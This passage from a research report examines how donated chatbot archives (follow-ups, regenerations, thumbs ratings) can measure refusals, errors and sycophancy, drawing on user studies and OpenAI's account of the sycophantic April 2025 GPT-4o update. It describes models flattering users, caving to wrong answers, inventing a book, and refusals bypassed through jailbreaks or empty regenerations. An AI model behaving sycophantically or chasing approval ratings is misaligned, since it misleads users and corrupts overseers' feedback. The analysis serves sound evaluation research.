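Kireyev applied this method to prompts with at least a slight moderation risk and had enough data for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for the prompt matters a great deal because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the reply. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an ordinary answer, but the adjusted gap was only 3 points and may be zero. A donation study that compared thumbs-down rates after refusals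 with those after all other answers could likewise mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of the refusal.

Across the 13 combinations, users sent another message after 3,046 of about 22,200 refusals, or 14%, while in the largest set of conversations between 36% and 41% of users continued after an ordinary answer. Even if all 3,046 messages had been new attempts at the same request, a search for rephrasings within the conversation would have missed 86% of the refusals. Some of the users who didn't reply probably tried again in a new conversation, as Deshmukh and colleagues' results suggest.

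The users who did continue after a refusal mostly still wanted the same thing. Of their messages with any text, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.5% after an ordinary answer. Complaints without a retry were eight times as common as after an ordinary answer. So a rephrasing that follows a refusal is good evidence of a reaction to it, but the absence of a rephrasing is almost no evidence either way.

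In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just declined to write. These users were in effect regenerating the answer, so a script that drops empty messages would accidentally delete these retries.

The strength of the reaction also varies too much for researchers to infer the number of refusals from it. For GPT-4o, follow-up fell by 7.6 points per refusal among the risky prompts in WildChat's general traffic, but by 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had enriched with risky prompts. The table shows the consequences for three releases of GPT-4. Its last column is the product of the two before it.

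| GPT-4 release | First answers that were refusals | Drop in follow-up after a refusal | Follow-ups lost per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 4.1% | 17.4 points | 7 |
| November 2023 | 16.3% | 13.4 points | 22 |
| January 2024 | 9.3% | 9.8 points | 9 |

The January 2024 release refused more than twice as often as the March 2023 one, but each refusal seems to have driven fewer people away. Judging by lost follow-ups alone would put the increase at only about a quarter. The estimates of the drop in follow-ups are imprecise, their ranges overlap, and each release had its own users and prompts. A donation study that compared two models by their users' reactions would face the same uncertainty but could not detect it.

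### Disliked refusals and mistaken refusals

Users can give a thumbs-down to a justified refusal and leave a mistaken one unrated. Suppose a man asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing, and clicks thumbs-down when the model refuses. Suppose also that a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a sedative, and when the model refuses, she looks it up in a reference book on the ward without rating the refusal.

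Experimental evidence suggests that this problem is general. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 480 people, varied how a chatbot handled requests and whether the motive behind them was benign. The chatbot's way of responding explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the answer, while the motive explained 0.04%. Direct refusals consistently got the worst reactions, and partial compliance got the mildest. Participants were evidently judging how the chatbot had treated them and hardly considered whether the request deserved a refusal.

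Wording may have a similar effect outside the laboratory. When Kireyev divided one GPT-4 release's refusals by length, follow-up fell by 16.6 points after the shorter ones and 9.6 points after the longer ones. If a company rewrites its refusals to be longer and gentler, thumbs-down ratings may fall even though the model still declines the same requests.

To count mistaken refusals, coders have to judge the request itself, using written rules and whatever context the archive provides. They should also look for requests that the model answered but should have declined. User complaints won't reveal these cases, because the users got what they wanted.

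### Counting refusals from the text

Refusals are better counted from the answers themselves, because the text usually shows whether the chatbot refused. Software could detect refusals fairly well even in the early days of ChatGPT. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) reports that BERT, a small language model, identified refusals among hand-labelled answers with 96.5% accuracy. A simpler statistical model reached 90.6%, relying on expressions such as "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model".

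When refusals are rare, even an accurate classifier can overcount them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are refusals, and a classifier is right 96.5% of the time about both refusals and other answers. It will find about 48 of the 50 refusals but also flag about 33 ordinary answers. The apparent refusal rate is 8.1% instead of 5%, and about 41% of the flagged answers aren't refusals. Coders should check the flagged answers and a random sample of the others.

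Labelers disagree more about partial refusals than outright ones. Kireyev used two language models to label refusals, and they agreed on 89% of first answers. But for GPT-4o-mini in WildChat's general traffic, 978 of 7,348 conversations with risky prompts (13%) were refusals under the main label, while the second model on its own found 339 (5%). Kireyev suspects that GPT-4o-mini often gave partial refusals of the form "I cannot do X, but here is Y". Studies should report full and partial refusals separately, so that readers can see how much the total depends on how partial ones are counted.

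The choice of denominator also affects how much a refusal rate shifts when people change what they ask. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, assume that refusals can affect whether people send risky prompts at all, and model that decision. If donors learn that a chatbot won't discuss drugs and stop asking, its refusals per 1,000 answers will fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Refusals per 1,000 sensitive requests would be less affected, though the remaining requests may be milder.

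Researchers can use a language model to label refusals, but they shouldn't use it to judge how users reacted to them. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that model judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A team that asked a model to guess which refusals had annoyed users would probably underestimate the annoyance, mainly for ethical refusals.

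Once coders have labelled the refusals, a team can compare regenerations, edits and thumbs-down ratings after refusals with those after ordinary answers to similar prompts, but this takes a lot of data. Kireyev required at least 500 refusals for each combination of model and dataset. At a refusal rate of 2%, a donation study of the same precision would need about 25,000 conversations with one model.

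### Which errors users notice

With errors, the traces have a harder job because the user first has to realise that something is wrong. The sensitivity of a trace is then the product of two probabilities:

sensitivity = P(user notices the error) × P(user leaves a trace, given that they noticed)

The second probability covers both minding the error and acting on it. The first depends on what the user knows and how easily they can check the answer, so it can vary widely between tasks. The invented example below has 100 errors in each of three tasks.

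| Task | Errors | Noticed | Leave a trace once noticed | Errors with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the user runs | 100 | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| Facts in a familiar subject | 100 | 40% | 20% | 8 |
| Facts in an unfamiliar subject | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The model makes the same number of errors in each task, but judging by the traces, it seems eight times worse at code than at unfamiliar subjects. Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new model makes only 80 errors in familiar subjects, but they sound more plausible, so users notice 20% of them instead of 40%. The number of errors that leave a trace falls from 8 to about 3. A researcher who counted traces would report a 60% improvement when the real one was 20%.

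### Students' repairs

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* shows how people respond to errors when they use ChatGPT for their own work. Its researchers hand-coded 1,882 of the 10,536 messages that the 36 undergraduates donated and used GPT-4o to label the whole set. They describe "repair", which means diagnosing a bad answer and recovering from it. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* reports the same numbers of students, conversations and messages, so the two papers almost certainly use the same donations, and this report treats them as one body of evidence.

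The students used three main repair moves. They overrode the model's approach (one told it never to use a certain function in their code), flatly rejected an answer and restated the task, or insisted, as in "i said its A, so say that". The best-informed repairs came from students who knew the subject, such as one who noticed that ChatGPT had left the density out of a derivation about a buffer tank and supplied the corrected equation.

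How students checked an answer also depended on how easy it was to check. They ran code immediately to test it, but judged conceptual answers by whether they sounded right given what the students already knew, which is a much weaker test when the subject is new. This fits the difference between code and unfamiliar subjects in the table above, although the study doesn't measure how many errors students noticed in either.

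Students rarely challenged the model openly. The word "wrong" occurs 80 times in the 10,536 messages, and "are you sure" six times. Some uses of "wrong" may come from pasted homework questions, and other complaints use different words, so neither count measures how often the model erred. Only seven of the 36 students showed what the researchers call trust calibration, which includes questioning the model's confidence and checking its answers against other sources.

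ChatGPT recommended a novel that doesn't exist to one student looking for recent young-adult fiction. It supplied a detailed synopsis and a publication date of January 2022, although it had elsewhere given September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. When the student asked where to find the book, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and left.

The student left without complaining about a completely invented book. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* interprets quiet exits like this one as a tacit loss of trust, but the student may equally have believed the answer and gone to look for the book. A researcher can't tell from the archive which happened.

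Politeness isn't evidence of a correct answer either. The researchers noticed that students often became more polite after an error. When ChatGPT got a logic quiz question wrong several times and apologised, one student patiently asked again and wrote, "there is no issue tho".

The model's apologies are an imperfect alternative measure of error. "I apologize" occurs 415 times, about five times as often as "wrong", but a model may apologise when it declines a request or when a user wrongly tells it that it has made a mistake. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* describes a 141-turn session with both real and imagined errors. Early on, the student argued for an incorrect answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times and ended on the student's wrong choice. Later, ChatGPT rejected a valid variable name in the programming language R, and the student correctly objected.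 In a third dispute, the student repeatedly insisted that a malformed file name was right, and ChatGPT did not give in.

Only one of the three objections concerned an answer that was wrong to begin with. A single session can't establish a positive predictive value, but it shows why coders have to check the facts even when a user sounds certain. Coders should also count errors that the model made by giving in to the user, which a search of the user's complaints won't find.

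The same paper tests whether errors and refusals affect how much students use ChatGPT. Students tended to send fewer messages after weeks in which ChatGPT gave more inconsistent or unintended answers, and after weeks in which it more often stated a limitation, such as having no access to current events. The two estimates were similar. In a second model, however, both kinds of response were associated with a longer history of use. The researchers attribute the contrast to what students expected and how the exchange developed. It could also be an accident of modelling 42 message categories with only 36 students, or arise because long-term users have more time to encounter both kinds of response. A drop in use is therefore a poor measure of how many errors ChatGPT made.

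Observational records like these can't show what share of errors people notice, because nobody knows how many wrong answers the students accepted. Researchers could estimate that share by planting errors in an experiment. For example, they could give 50 participants 20 answers each on subjects the participants normally ask about, put a plausible mistake in half of the answers, and let them work in an ordinary chat interface. If participants later identified 150 of the 500 mistakes but had left a trace on only 30, the detection rate would be 30% and the sensitivity of the traces 6%. People who know they are in a study may read more carefully than usual, so both figures would probably be higher than in everyday use.

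### What each trace adds

Regenerations are useful for studying refusals because the prompt stays the same. Suppose donors regenerated 40 refusals and 12 of the second versions complied. The model's decision was inconsistent in at least those 12 cases. The calculation has to exclude the first versions, because all 40 were selected for being refusals. For errors, a regeneration gives coders two answers to compare. Even without knowing which temperature is correct, a coder can see that the baker's 157 and 177 degrees can't both be right. Agreement between two versions proves much less, because a model can repeat its mistake.

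When a user edits a prompt after a refusal, the edit can show why they think the model declined. If someone adds that a locked cabinet is theirs and the model then helps, it may have first refused because it lacked that context. The explanation may also be untrue, because many people try jailbreak tactics after a refusal. Edits are the weakest trace for errors because so many of them change the request.

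Thumbs ratings can help a team compare two ways of wording a refusal, because they show whether someone disliked it enough to click, but they don't show whether the refusal was justified. A thumbs-down is a reasonable place to look for errors, especially in code and other work that users can test, but a thumbs-up from a user who doesn't know the subject is weak evidence that the answer was correct.

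Paired choices provide the clearest evidence that people prefer an answer to a refusal, if the archive contains them and one of the two responses is a refusal. If models refused independently 2% of the time, about 4% of pairs would include exactly one refusal. For errors, two conflicting answers may alert a user to a problem they would have missed after seeing only one, but the user still needs to know which answer is right.

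## Testing the traces against sycophancy

### Why the sign can reverse

Traces miss most refusals and errors, but the reactions they do record are mostly negative, because few people like a refusal or a wrong answer once they notice it. Sycophancy is harder to detect this way because users may like it. For example, a user whose business plan contains an addition error may click thumbs-up if the model says the plan is ready for investors, but thumbs-down if it points out the error.

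*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains this by people's wish to think well of themselves, which makes them welcome praise and like whoever gives it. It cites experiments in which flattery from a computer improved people's mood and their ratings of the computer, even when they knew the flattery was insincere or inaccurate. So a user can recognise flattery and still reward it.

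An invented example shows how this affects a measure. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 6% of sycophantic answers and 3% of candid ones, and a thumbs-down to 1% of sycophantic answers and 2% of candid ones. A company then replaces its model with a more sycophantic one.

| | Sycophantic answers | Candid answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 800 | 36 | 18 |
| New model | 600 | 400 | 48 | 14 |

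Sycophancy has tripled, but thumbs-down ratings have fallen by 22% and thumbs-up ratings have risen by a third. Thumbs-down ratings are also a poor way to find sycophantic answers. Under the old model, only 2 of the 18 thumbs-down ratings (11%) are on sycophantic answers, compared with 20% of answers picked at random.

Users can regenerate an answer or edit a prompt to get either a kinder answer or a more candid one. The owner of the business plan might regenerate the candid answer in the hope of a kinder one, or edit the prompt to say that an accountant has already checked the table. Another user might distrust the praise and edit the prompt to ask for an honest opinion, and a count of edits would not distinguish the two.

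### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals score different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included memory changes and fresher data.

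Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. It judges these tests by measures such as thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and none of the evaluations tracked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

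The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account mixes things the company observed with its explanation of them:

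| Claim | How firmly OpenAI makes it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
| Training included an additional signal from thumbs ratings | As fact |
| The A/B test seemed favourable, and some testers were uneasy | As fact |
| The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | As a belief |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the shift towards agreement | As likely |
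| Memory can make sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

To establish that the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would need to train the same update with and without it and compare the two models' answers. In its account, OpenAI reports no such test and calls its explanation an early assessment. So the episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic, though they may well have contributed.

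The A/B test is the greater concern for anyone planning to measure sycophancy from traces. It could draw on thumbs ratings and paired choices, the kinds of evidence researchers hope to find in export archives, yet its results were favourable for a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI doesn't give the result for each measure, or say whether the feedback that helped reveal the problem after the release was thumbs-down ratings, written complaints or something else.

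Thumbs ratings used in training influence the model they are supposed to measure. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings can increase both sycophancy and the share of thumbs-up.

### Ratings of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* looks for a similar pattern in everyday ratings. Its researchers sampled over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. An automatic classifier flagged those with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning the interaction could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The classifier also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it.

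The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-up in each group with the baseline, the share across all the rated interactions.

| What is distorted | Example | Thumbs-up share where the potential exists | Thumbs-up share where the harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that people are conspiring against them | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner toxic, and the user accepts the verdict | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
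| Actions | Claude writes a break-up message, and the user sends it unchanged | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

People may only be able to object to harm they recognise, which would explain the right-hand column. A user who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but one who has come to believe in a conspiracy may think that Claude helped them see the truth. If so, ratings will be most misleading when users are most convinced by the distortion.

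But the method partly produces this contrast. For value judgements and actions, the signs of harm often included expressions of regret, so the classifier tended to select dissatisfied users. A person who followed Claude's script and never regretted it would probably not appear in that group. Realised harm was also very rare in the study's separate sample of ordinary conversations.

The main result, that users rated potentially harmful interactions favourably, has other limits. The researchers treated each rating as applying to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding a useful paragraph on tenancy law, for example, rather than the validation around it. They also had no alternative answers to compare, and the same users might have rated a more careful reply even higher. The raters were self-selected, as with all thumbs ratings. Still, the researchers reasonably argue that the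 ratings should have been lower if people had noticed and disliked these interactions.

The categories are also broader than sycophancy. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation, so the belief category comes closest to a test of sycophancy. The risk to actions came mainly from complete scripts, such as break-up messages, which Claude can write without flattering the user.

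*Who's in Charge?* also tests a preference model, which companies use to score answers during training. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to create 3,600 candidate prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers the preference model scored highest didn't substantially change the share that were disempowering. This model had been trained to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may explain why its scores didn't reflect the raters' apparent preference. A team therefore can't assume that a preference model's scores will match the thumbs ratings in its donors' archives.

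### Experiments on sycophantic answers

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a sycophantic answer, so a difference in ratings is easier to interpret. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

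In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports the ratings for the first of the two experiments with imagined conflicts and for the live chat. Quality ratings were about 9% higher in both. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect was 0.64 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.97) in the imagined-conflict experiment and 0.46 points (0.27 to 0.66) in the live chat.

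Participants gave better ratings to the replies that left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

These experiments compared agreement with disagreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In the experiment closest to a paired choice, 500 people had short conversations, in random order, with three unlabelled chatbots that had the same instructions about tone and formatting. One affirmed their views, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. The participants then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

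People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say that it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In an earlier experiment with 391 people, participants similarly felt that a sycophantic chatbot gave them more emotional support than a neutral one, but saw no clear difference in the practical advice. A thumbs-up on a sycophantic answer may therefore reflect whether the user felt understood more than whether they thought the advice was good.

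The preference may also last. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than people with the other two chatbots did, and they felt increasingly understood over time. The chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, so the study can't show what happens when a chatbot learns what a particular person likes to hear.

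A large increase in sycophancy can also leave ratings unchanged. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to make one "objective" and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and left a fourth without special instructions. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and rated it out of five.

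| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Differences in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from either sycophantic version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

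Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the version without instructions. Ratings did not detectably differ between the version without instructions and the strongly sycophantic one, even though the sycophantic version's accuracy under pressure was about 51 points lower. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences. The ratings and the accuracy also come from different tasks, so participants didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may have disliked the objective version's tone, which Naveed and Fain didn't vary separately from its tendency to disagree.

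*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) suggests that approval can fall when replies become too flattering. Participants saw replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Their evaluations improved from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then declined once the replies became sycophantic. Participants could tell the levels apart, and the largest jump in perceived sycophancy was between affirmative and sycophantic. In personal relationship conflicts, however, perceived warmth rose again at the highest level.

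The experiments are easier to reconcile if people like moderate agreement, dislike criticism and react less predictably to heavy flattery. The sycophantic chatbot that most people chose in the three-way comparison may have been closer to "affirmative" than to "hyper-sycophantic". This pattern of reactions would make ratings even harder to use. Suppose a model gets 75% thumbs-up when it is neutral, 80% when affirmative and 75% when sycophantic. A researcher who observes 75% can't tell whether the model is neutral or sycophantic. A rise from 75% to 80% could mean that a neutral model has become more agreeable or that a sycophantic one has become less so.

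### Users who dislike flattery

Some users notice flattery and resent it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from July to December 2025. Some people complained that the chatbot opened by praising every question, or that it approved business ideas they had made deliberately weak to test it. Others valued the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health.

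The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive ones. They counted words from fixed lists, which can easily misclassify sarcasm or criticism of something else. People who post about sycophancy have also probably thought about it more than most users. The figures make it unsafe to assume that everyone enjoys flattery, but they don't show that ChatGPT users in general are evenly divided.

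Many of the reactions Noshin and colleagues describe would leave none of the four traces. Some users skip over the compliments, switch to another chatbot or stop asking for personal advice. Others write standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and about 8% of the discussions concerned such instructions or custom prompts. Where a ChatGPT archive includes these instructions, a team should search them for requests such as "don't flatter me". Such requests may be better evidence of dislike than thumbs ratings, though they also change ChatGPT's later answers.

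Users who suspect sycophancy sometimes ask the same question again with a different framing to see whether the chatbot changes its answer. If they do this by editing the prompt, coders could mistake the test for a changed request. Someone who submits a bad idea on purpose may also click thumbs-up on a sycophantic reply because they are pleased to have exposed the sycophancy.

The reaction also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire developed with 877 participants, who read conversations between a person and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The items fall into three groups, called facets. The table gives each facet's correlations with other ratings in two samples of just under 300 people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

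| Facet | Example of an item | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the person's viewpoint | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 | −0.08 and 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 | −0.27 and −0.33 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 | 0.26 and 0.26 |

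People tended to trust a chatbot less when they thought it was obsequious and more when they thought it was enthusiastic. Uncritical agreement made almost no difference. If a company removed the excessive flattery but kept the uncritical agreement, its ratings might improve while the model continued to endorse bad plans.

These participants were reading someone else's conversation, so the chatbot's agreement didn't improve their self-image. That may be why they were neutral about it, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' live chat preferred a chatbot that took their side. Donated ratings come from the people the chatbot was agreeing with, so the live chat is probably the better guide to their behaviour.

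Opposite reactions from different users can also cancel out. Suppose half of a study's donors give sycophantic answers more thumbs-up than candid ones and the other half do the opposite. The average may show no relationship between thumbs and sycophancy, even though every donor reacts to sycophancy. Where a donor has enough ratings, researchers should examine them separately before combining them with other donors' ratings.

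### Comparing kept and rejected versions

Traces can still help to answer the narrower question of whether people who have two versions of an answer tend to keep the more agreeable one. Naveed and Fain cite evidence from outside data donation that people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. The following test, which uses donated regenerations and paired choices, is a proposal.

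1. Select prompts that leave room for sycophancy, such as those in which users state an opinion, show their own work or describe their part in a quarrel. Leave out pairs in which either answer is a refusal, incomplete or identical to the other.

2. Identify the version that the user kept. In a paired choice, this is the one they selected. In a regeneration, it is the one they continued the conversation from, provided they didn't continue from both. If they left without continuing, drop the pair, because the current path alone doesn't show which answer they preferred.

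3. Give coders the earlier conversation and the two answers in random order. Hide the later messages, the ratings, the creation times and the version numbers.

4. Ask the coders which answer agrees more with the user, and separately which one flatters more. The facets of the Social Sycophancy Scale are a useful starting point.

5. Ask someone else to judge whether the agreement was justified. If the user's revenue table is correct, an answer that says so is not sycophantic.

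6. Reveal which version the user kept, and calculate how often it was the more agreeable one.

For example, the owner of the business plan writes, "The total in the revenue table is right, isn't it?" One answer is yes, and the other points out the addition error. Coders mark the first as more agreeable, and a second person confirms that the table is wrong. If the owner continues from the first answer, they have chosen a sycophantic answer over a candid one.

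A paired choice shows both answers together. If their order is random and users have no preference, the more agreeable answer should win half the time. Length and formatting can still affect which answer users choose, so the analysis needs the adjustments described earlier for paired choices.

Regenerations need a different comparison because most people will probably continue from whichever answer is on the screen, usually the newer one. The newer answer may also tend to be more agreeable. If users regenerate candid answers because they dislike them, a fresh attempt will often be kinder by chance. Suppose a team has 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly more agreeable:

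| | Pairs | Newer version kept | More agreeable version kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer version is more agreeable | 140 | 119 (85%) | 119 (85%) |
| Older version is more agreeable | 60 | 45 (75%) | 15 (25%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 164 (82%) | 134 (67%) |

Users kept the more agreeable version 67% of the time, but that figure also reflects their tendency to keep the newer version. They kept the newer version 85% of the time when it was more agreeable and 75% when it was less agreeable, so being more agreeable seems to raise its chance of being kept by ten percentage points. Weighting the two rows equally gives the more agreeable version a share of 55%, the average of 85% when it was newer and 25% when it was older.

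Even that ten-point difference is uncertain, because its standard error is about 6.4 points and its 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 22. A team would need about 500 pairs, split evenly between the two rows, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size. It would need more if a few donors supplied most of the pairs, because choices by the same person aren't independent.

A language model could do some of the coding. Rehani and colleagues had three models apply their scale to 838 conversations, and all three models' scores clearly separated the chatbots designed to be sycophantic from those designed not to be. That was an easy test because the two groups were designed to be very different, whereas two answers to the same prompt may differ by one sentence.

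The models also seem to fail to separate the facets of sycophancy. On the five-point excitement items, people rated the sycophantic chatbots about 0.4 points higher than the others, while the models rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. A model that classifies an answer as sycophantic may rate it higher on every facet. Human coders should therefore check a sample of the pairs, especially if the study is meant to show whether users keep agreement, flattery or enthusiasm.

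The result describes which answers people select, not how often the model is sycophantic. Suppose one model gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the two answers in each pair are independent. For both models, an average of 18 pairs in 100 will contain exactly one sycophantic answer. If users choose in the same way, comparing kept and rejected versions will give the same result for both models.

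The remaining pairs do distinguish the models, because both answers will be sycophantic in 1 pair in 100 for the first model and 81 in 100 for the second. But even a count of every sycophantic answer in these pairs would cover only prompts where a user chose to regenerate the answer or the company chose to show two, and the model may behave differently on other prompts.

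## Calculating the bias from selective rating and selective donation

### The share of rated answers

Users rate few answers and don't pick them at random. The resulting bias depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of all answers that show the target behaviour, *r*₁ the rating propensity of answers with the behaviour, and *r*₀ the rating propensity of answers without it. In a set of *N* answers, *N*·*p* show the behaviour, and users rate *N*·*p*·*r*₁ of them on average. The other *N*·(1 − *p*) answers collect *N*·(1 − *p*)·*r*₀ ratings. Dividing the rated answers with the behaviour by all the rated answers cancels *N*:

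share among rated answers = *p*·*r*₁ / (*p*·*r*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*r*₀)

If *r*₁ and *r*₀ stand for the chances of a thumbs-down alone, the formula also gives the positive predictive value of a thumbs-down. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 answers, users gave a thumbs-down to 16% of the wrong answers and about 1.3% of the correct ones. With 5% of the answers wrong, the formula gives 40%, the same as the table.

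The bias is easier to see in odds, the number of answers with the behaviour for each answer without it:

odds among rated answers = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *r*₁ / *r*₀

The bias depends only on how many times more likely users are to rate an answer with the behaviour than one without it. If they are equally likely to rate both kinds, the rated answers are representative, even if they rate only one answer in a thousand. If they are four times as likely to rate answers with the behaviour, the odds of the behaviour calculated from rated answers are four times too high.

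### Equal shares, unequal ratings

Suppose one study counts refusals and another counts sycophantic answers, and each behaviour occurs in 5% of answers. Users often object to refusals but seldom to sycophancy. The last column shows the refusal study repeated a year later, when users complain half as often about all other answers.

| | Refusals | Sycophantic answers | Refusals, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
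| True share of all answers | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a thumbs-down with the behaviour | 4% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Chance of a thumbs-down without it | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-down ratings per 100,000 answers | 1,150 | 770 | 675 |
| Thumbs-down ratings on the behaviour | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Share of thumbs-down ratings | 17.4% | 1.3% | 29.6% |

Among thumbs-down answers, refusals seem about 13 times as common as sycophancy, although each makes up 5% of all answers, which is odds of 1 to 19. Refusals get a thumbs-down four times as often as other answers, so their odds among thumbs-down answers are 4 to 19, or 4 in 23. Sycophantic answers get one a quarter as often as other answers, so their odds are 1 to 76, or 1 in 77.

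Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias. If users clicked thumbs-down ten times as often, on 40% of refusals and 10% of other answers, refusals would still make up 17.4% of the thumbs-down ratings. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. With 1,150 ratings, the usual 95% interval runs from about 15% to 20%, well above the true refusal rate of 5%.

In the last column, refusals are no more common than before and users dislike them just as much, but the share of thumbs-down ratings that fall on refusals rises by 70%. Perhaps a new model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so users have less to complain about. A researcher who plotted this share would report a growing problem with refusals. Dividing the number of refusals rated thumbs-down by the total number of answers would avoid this mistake, because that rate is 2 per 1,000 in both years. This works only while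 *r*₁ stays the same, and gentler refusals could lower it.

### Data missing not at random

The ratings that users never gave are missing data, and how much harm they do depends on why they are missing. Researchers met this problem in recommender systems, which use people's past ratings to predict what else they will like. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, take three categories from the statisticians Little and Rubin, which apply to chatbots as follows:

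- Ratings are missing completely at random if every answer has the same chance of a rating, as though users tossed a coin.
- Ratings are missing at random if the chance depends only on things the researcher has on record. For example, users might rate 2% of coding answers and 0.5% of cooking answers, whether the answers are right or wrong. The pooled ratings would then contain too much coding, but the ratings within each topic would be representative.
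- Ratings are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, as when a user clicks because the answer is bad.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because ratings can meet this condition even when rating habits differ a great deal between topics or people. It means that the quality of an answer has no link to its chance of being rated once the researcher has accounted for those recorded differences. If a link remains, an analysis that ignores the reasons for rating will be biased.

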